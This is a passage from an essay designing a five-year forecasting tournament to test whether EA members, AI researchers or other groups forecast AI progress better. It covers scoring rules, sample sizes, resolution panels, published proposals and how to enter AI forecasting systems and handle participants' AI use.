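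Pundits have the most to lose, so the organisers should offer them anonymity, as Tetlock did. Some will still refuse. Researchers could ask several readers who don't know the outcomes to turn those pundits' published statements into probabilities, but they should report these scores separately because readers interpret the same words very differently.

### Drawing the questions

Before each round, the organisers would build a bank of several hundred questions in four equal parts: benchmark scores, products, economic effects and regulation. Members of every group could submit questions. The organisers would then publicly draw 15 questions at random from each part, because an organiser who chose by hand could decide the winner by asking more about one group's best subject. The draw also keeps the mix of topics the same in every round. The organisers should publish a score for each topic as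 well as the total. Within each topic, thresholds should fall on both sides of the current trend, so that the result doesn't depend only on whether progress is fast or slow.

The wording of each question has to settle details that look trivial in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, LM Arena, and that this version differed substantially from the one Meta released. A question about the top score there would have to specify whether such a version counts. The same review notes that outside evaluators often measure lower scores than developers report, so each question should also specify whose measurement decides it.

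Some disputes about outcomes will remain. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, recommend further work on "resolution councils", panels that rule on outcomes that are hard to judge. The judges shouldn't know what each group forecast, so that they can't favour any group.

Employees of AI companies may know results that nobody else has seen. The organisers should therefore not assign them questions about their own company's models. A planner might still want those forecasts, so the organisers could collect them separately.

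### Running a wave

All the groups would forecast during the same week. If a company announced something as important as OpenAI's o3 midweek, the organisers would drop the affected questions for everyone. They should decide this before any outcomes are known.

Everyone would also receive the same information sheet, with the current record on each measure, its date and the results of the past two years. The organisers would need to check the sheet carefully, because AI Digest's survey gave respondents an out-of-date record for Cybench. A sheet probably helps the public more than researchers, who already know much of it. The organisers could measure this by withholding the sheet from a random tenth of each group. If researchers beat the public only when neither has the sheet, their advantage comes from knowing the current facts.

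Each participant would answer 12 of the 60 questions, three on each topic, assigned at random. The software would accept only a complete set, so nobody could improve their average by skipping hard questions. A set would take about an hour and a half at the pace of the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

Participants in every group would receive the same fixed fee, say $150, and a payment for accuracy on each question:

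$$\$10\times\left(1-(x-y)^2\right),$$

where $x$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% earns $9.60 if the event happens and $3.60 if it doesn't. Because the payment never falls below zero, it needs no cut-off of the kind that made METR's payment rule improper. It also pays everyone. A prize for first place alone would encourage people to exaggerate, since cautious forecasters rarely finish first.

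The money is a weak incentive, though. Improving an average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20 earns an extra 50 cents a question, which will matter to few AI researchers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that rewards strengthen people's own motivation when they see the rewards as recognition of a personal achievement. Private feedback after each wave, and public credit for the best forecasters who want it, might therefore motivate participants more than a larger payment would.

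### Scoring the groups

The organisers would publish two scores for each group. The first, the average score of individual members, is useful to someone choosing a single adviser. The second is for someone convening a panel. To calculate it, the organisers would draw 20 members' forecasts at random for each question, score their median, and repeat the draw a thousand times. Using 20 from every group removes the advantage a larger group would get from a more stable median.

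The organisers would announce in advance that the Brier score was the main measure. They could also publish log scores, after limiting forecasts to between 1% and 99% so that a single answer of 0% couldn't decide the result.

Before the week began, the organisers would record simple baseline forecasts for the same questions. One baseline would assume no change, and another would assume that the trend continues. Where there is no trend, the organisers would use the past frequency of similar events. A planner would have little reason to consult a group that was more accurate than every other group but less accurate than the trend line.

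A new wave of questions would start every six months, after the previous questions had resolved. Participants could then learn from their mistakes, so the same people would be less likely to be wrong in every wave because of a single surprise, such as a sudden improvement in language models.

### An example: EA members against AI researchers

| | Illustrative number |
|---|---|
| People recruited | 300 EA members and 300 AI researchers |
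| Invitations to AI researchers, if 5% accept | 6,000 |
| Questions per wave | 60 |
| Answers to each question from each group | 60, or 30 if half the participants leave |
| Waves | 10, six months apart |
| Duration | 5 years |
| Total payments | About $1.5 million |

The number of waves depends on how closely the questions are related. Suppose one group's leads on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1 if the questions share a topic and 0.01 if they don't. Each question shares its topic with 14 others and differs in topic from 45, so the effective number of questions in a wave is

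$$\frac{60}{1+14\times0.1+45\times0.01}\approx21.$$

Splitting the 600 questions across ten independent waves would give an effective sample of 210 questions, slightly more than the 196 needed to detect a gap of 0.03 in Brier scores. Asking all 600 in one wave would give an effective sample of only 29.

With the standard deviation of 0.15 assumed earlier for the lead on a single question, the average lead after ten waves would have a standard error of about 0.01. This ignores the smaller uncertainty from who happened to join. The organisers could then commit to these verdicts before the first wave:

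| Average lead after ten waves | Verdict |
|---|---|
| EA members ahead by more than 0.02 | EA members forecast AI better |
| AI researchers ahead by more than 0.02 | AI researchers forecast AI better |
| Either group ahead by less than 0.01 | Practical tie |
| Either group ahead by 0.01 to 0.02 | Undecided |

A lead below 0.01 counts as a tie because the 95% confidence interval would exclude a gap as large as 0.03. If one group were better by 0.03, the study would identify the better group about 80% of the time. If the groups were equally good, the study would find a tie about 65% of the time, a false winner 5% of the time and no clear result the other 30% or so.

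These verdicts would apply to individual members' average scores, because Levermore's question was about average members. The panels of 20 would get a separate verdict, which could differ.

The winning group should also stay ahead when the organisers leave out any one wave. If EA members led in half-years when AI progressed faster than the trend but trailed when it progressed more slowly, their advantage would come from expecting fast progress. A lead in both kinds of half-year would be much better evidence of skill.

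The calculation makes the optimistic assumption that the waves are independent. If AI keeps beating expectations and one group is slow to adjust, the same error will affect several waves. With a correlation of 0.1 between the waves' results, ten waves would provide only about as much information as five independent ones, and the smallest gap the study could reliably detect would rise from 0.03 to 0.04. The organisers could estimate this correlation as results came in and add waves if necessary.

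### Published proposals

Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their research agenda on a survey of people with experience in forecasting or economics. Of 32 people invited, 15 answered, and 12 of those rated research questions and methods from 1 to 5. They rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, at 4.62. Forecasting tournaments scored 2.99, the third-lowest rating among 29 methods. This is odd, because a tournament is one of the most direct ways to validate forecasts, but eight people rated tournaments, so the low score may reflect a few strong opinions.

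Their agenda suggests a much cheaper comparison, in which PhD students in AI answer the same questions as Metaculus's forecasters, at or near the closing date. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts until a question closes, so students who answered weeks earlier would have less information. The agenda recommends students partly because AI experts are few and could tire of repeated surveys. Students may forecast differently from senior researchers, but they would be well suited to a trial run of the five-year study, which would then need only about three hours a year from established researchers.

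RAND's 2026 review calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It proposes tracking the calibration of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, then giving more weight to the long-range forecasts of whichever did best. It doesn't list EA members, pundits or the public.

The longer horizon is more useful to planners but slows the test down. Ten waves of 24-month questions would take 20 years if they didn't overlap. One compromise would be to ask for probabilities at 6, 12 and 24 months on every question and base the main comparison on the six-month answers. The later outcomes would show whether the group that forecasts best over six months is also best over two years. RAND's plan for weighting forecasts depends on skill carrying over from short horizons to long ones, and the review calls the extension to long-range questions an open problem.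 It also warns that if AI advances fast enough, most of this research won't mature in time to matter, which is a good reason to publish results after every wave.

Forecasts about 2050 can't yet be scored against outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring instead, a method the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used. In its basic form, organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days. Because the split is random, neither team has a reason to expect unusual views from the other, but the rules must also prevent the teams from colluding or settling on an easy guess.

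Using the method to compare EA members with AI researchers would turn it into a test of how well EA members know the researchers' opinions. If EA members correctly predict that the researchers' median estimate for the chance of some disaster by 2050 will be 5%, the true risk could still be 1% or 20%.

The paper's partial answer is shadowing, in which organisers pair each question about the world with one about what other forecasters will say. In the five-year study, EA members and researchers would forecast both the outcome of each six-month question and the other group's median forecast. The organisers could then check whether people who predict the other group's forecasts well also predict events well. Karger and colleagues report a high correlation between the two kinds of accuracy in the short run. They would trust scores based on other people's opinions only if those scores proved useful,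 for example by predicting real outcomes. Even a strong correlation over six months would be only modest evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050.

They also want short-term questions that are closely related to a long-term outcome but only weakly related to each other. Such questions would help this study too.

### Entering AI systems

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the AI forecasting company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If an AI system is as accurate as the best human group, a planner may have little reason to convene a panel. The study should therefore score AI systems alongside the five groups.

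Results from 2026 suggest that the contest would be close. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi AI's system had become the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's market questions. These questions often concern one-off events, so they test judgement more than the automatically generated dataset questions do. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Both comparisons still use forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024.

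Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, its own comparison of people and AI, in February. Its professional forecasters were still ahead then, and it projected that AI models would overtake them by mid-2027. AI systems caught up sooner in the Metaculus Cup, its seasonal contest. In spring, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. A bot won it on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

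The Cup is weak evidence about the best human forecasters. It has only about fifty questions, and just two people from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. The Hindustan Times adds that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and that the contest covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

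General forecasting contests also may not show how well AI systems forecast AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It cites the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem during the year. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told its author, Scott Alexander, that asking an AI system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises its forecasts on every question about AI.

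Alexander gives two possible explanations for the underestimates. They may amount to one large error, since AI abilities tend to improve together, in which case forecasters should do better in future. Or the usual method of starting from past frequencies may work badly for AI, giving an advantage to people who reason from a theory of how AI improves. Repeated waves could help separate these explanations. If the second is right, superforecasters and AI systems that rely on past frequencies should keep forecasting too little progress, even after seeing their earlier mistakes.

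AI entries would need their own rules. Developers should register a fixed system before each wave, and each system should receive the same information sheet as everyone else and answer all 60 questions. The organisers should also enter a few ordinary models with a standard prompt, as Metaculus does, to show how much accuracy the specialised systems add. Google DeepMind and xAI have systems on ForecastBench. If they joined this study, the organisers should leave out their systems' forecasts about the companies' own products, as they would for human employees.

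### When participants use AI

Human forecasters already use AI for research. One forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats the company's system like another professional forecaster. Telling the Future estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author a week.

If both groups consult the same system, their forecasts will move closer together. Suppose EA members give a milestone a 60% chance and AI researchers give it 40%. If the milestone happens, the EA members lead by 0.20 in Brier score. If an AI system forecasts 70% and everyone averages that with their own forecast, the groups' forecasts become 65% and 55%, and the lead shrinks to 0.08. The study could then find a tie between groups whose own judgement differs a lot.

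Unequal use of AI would create a gap between equally skilled groups. In an experiment with 991 people, those who had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. If only one of two equally skilled groups used AI, a 25% improvement could lower its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15, which is a larger difference than the 0.03 gap the study is meant to detect.

A ban on AI use would be hard to enforce online. The organisers could instead ask everyone for a first forecast without AI, then give a random half of each group access to the same AI system. The other half would get the same extra time to revise their forecasts without it. The organisers could use the first forecasts to compare the groups' own judgement, and the revised ones to measure how much AI helps each group.

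Some people would probably use AI for their first forecast anyway. To estimate how much this affects the results, the organisers could ask a small random sample from each group to forecast in supervised sessions. If AI researchers lead in the unsupervised forecasts but not in the supervised ones, much of their apparent advantage may come from using AI.
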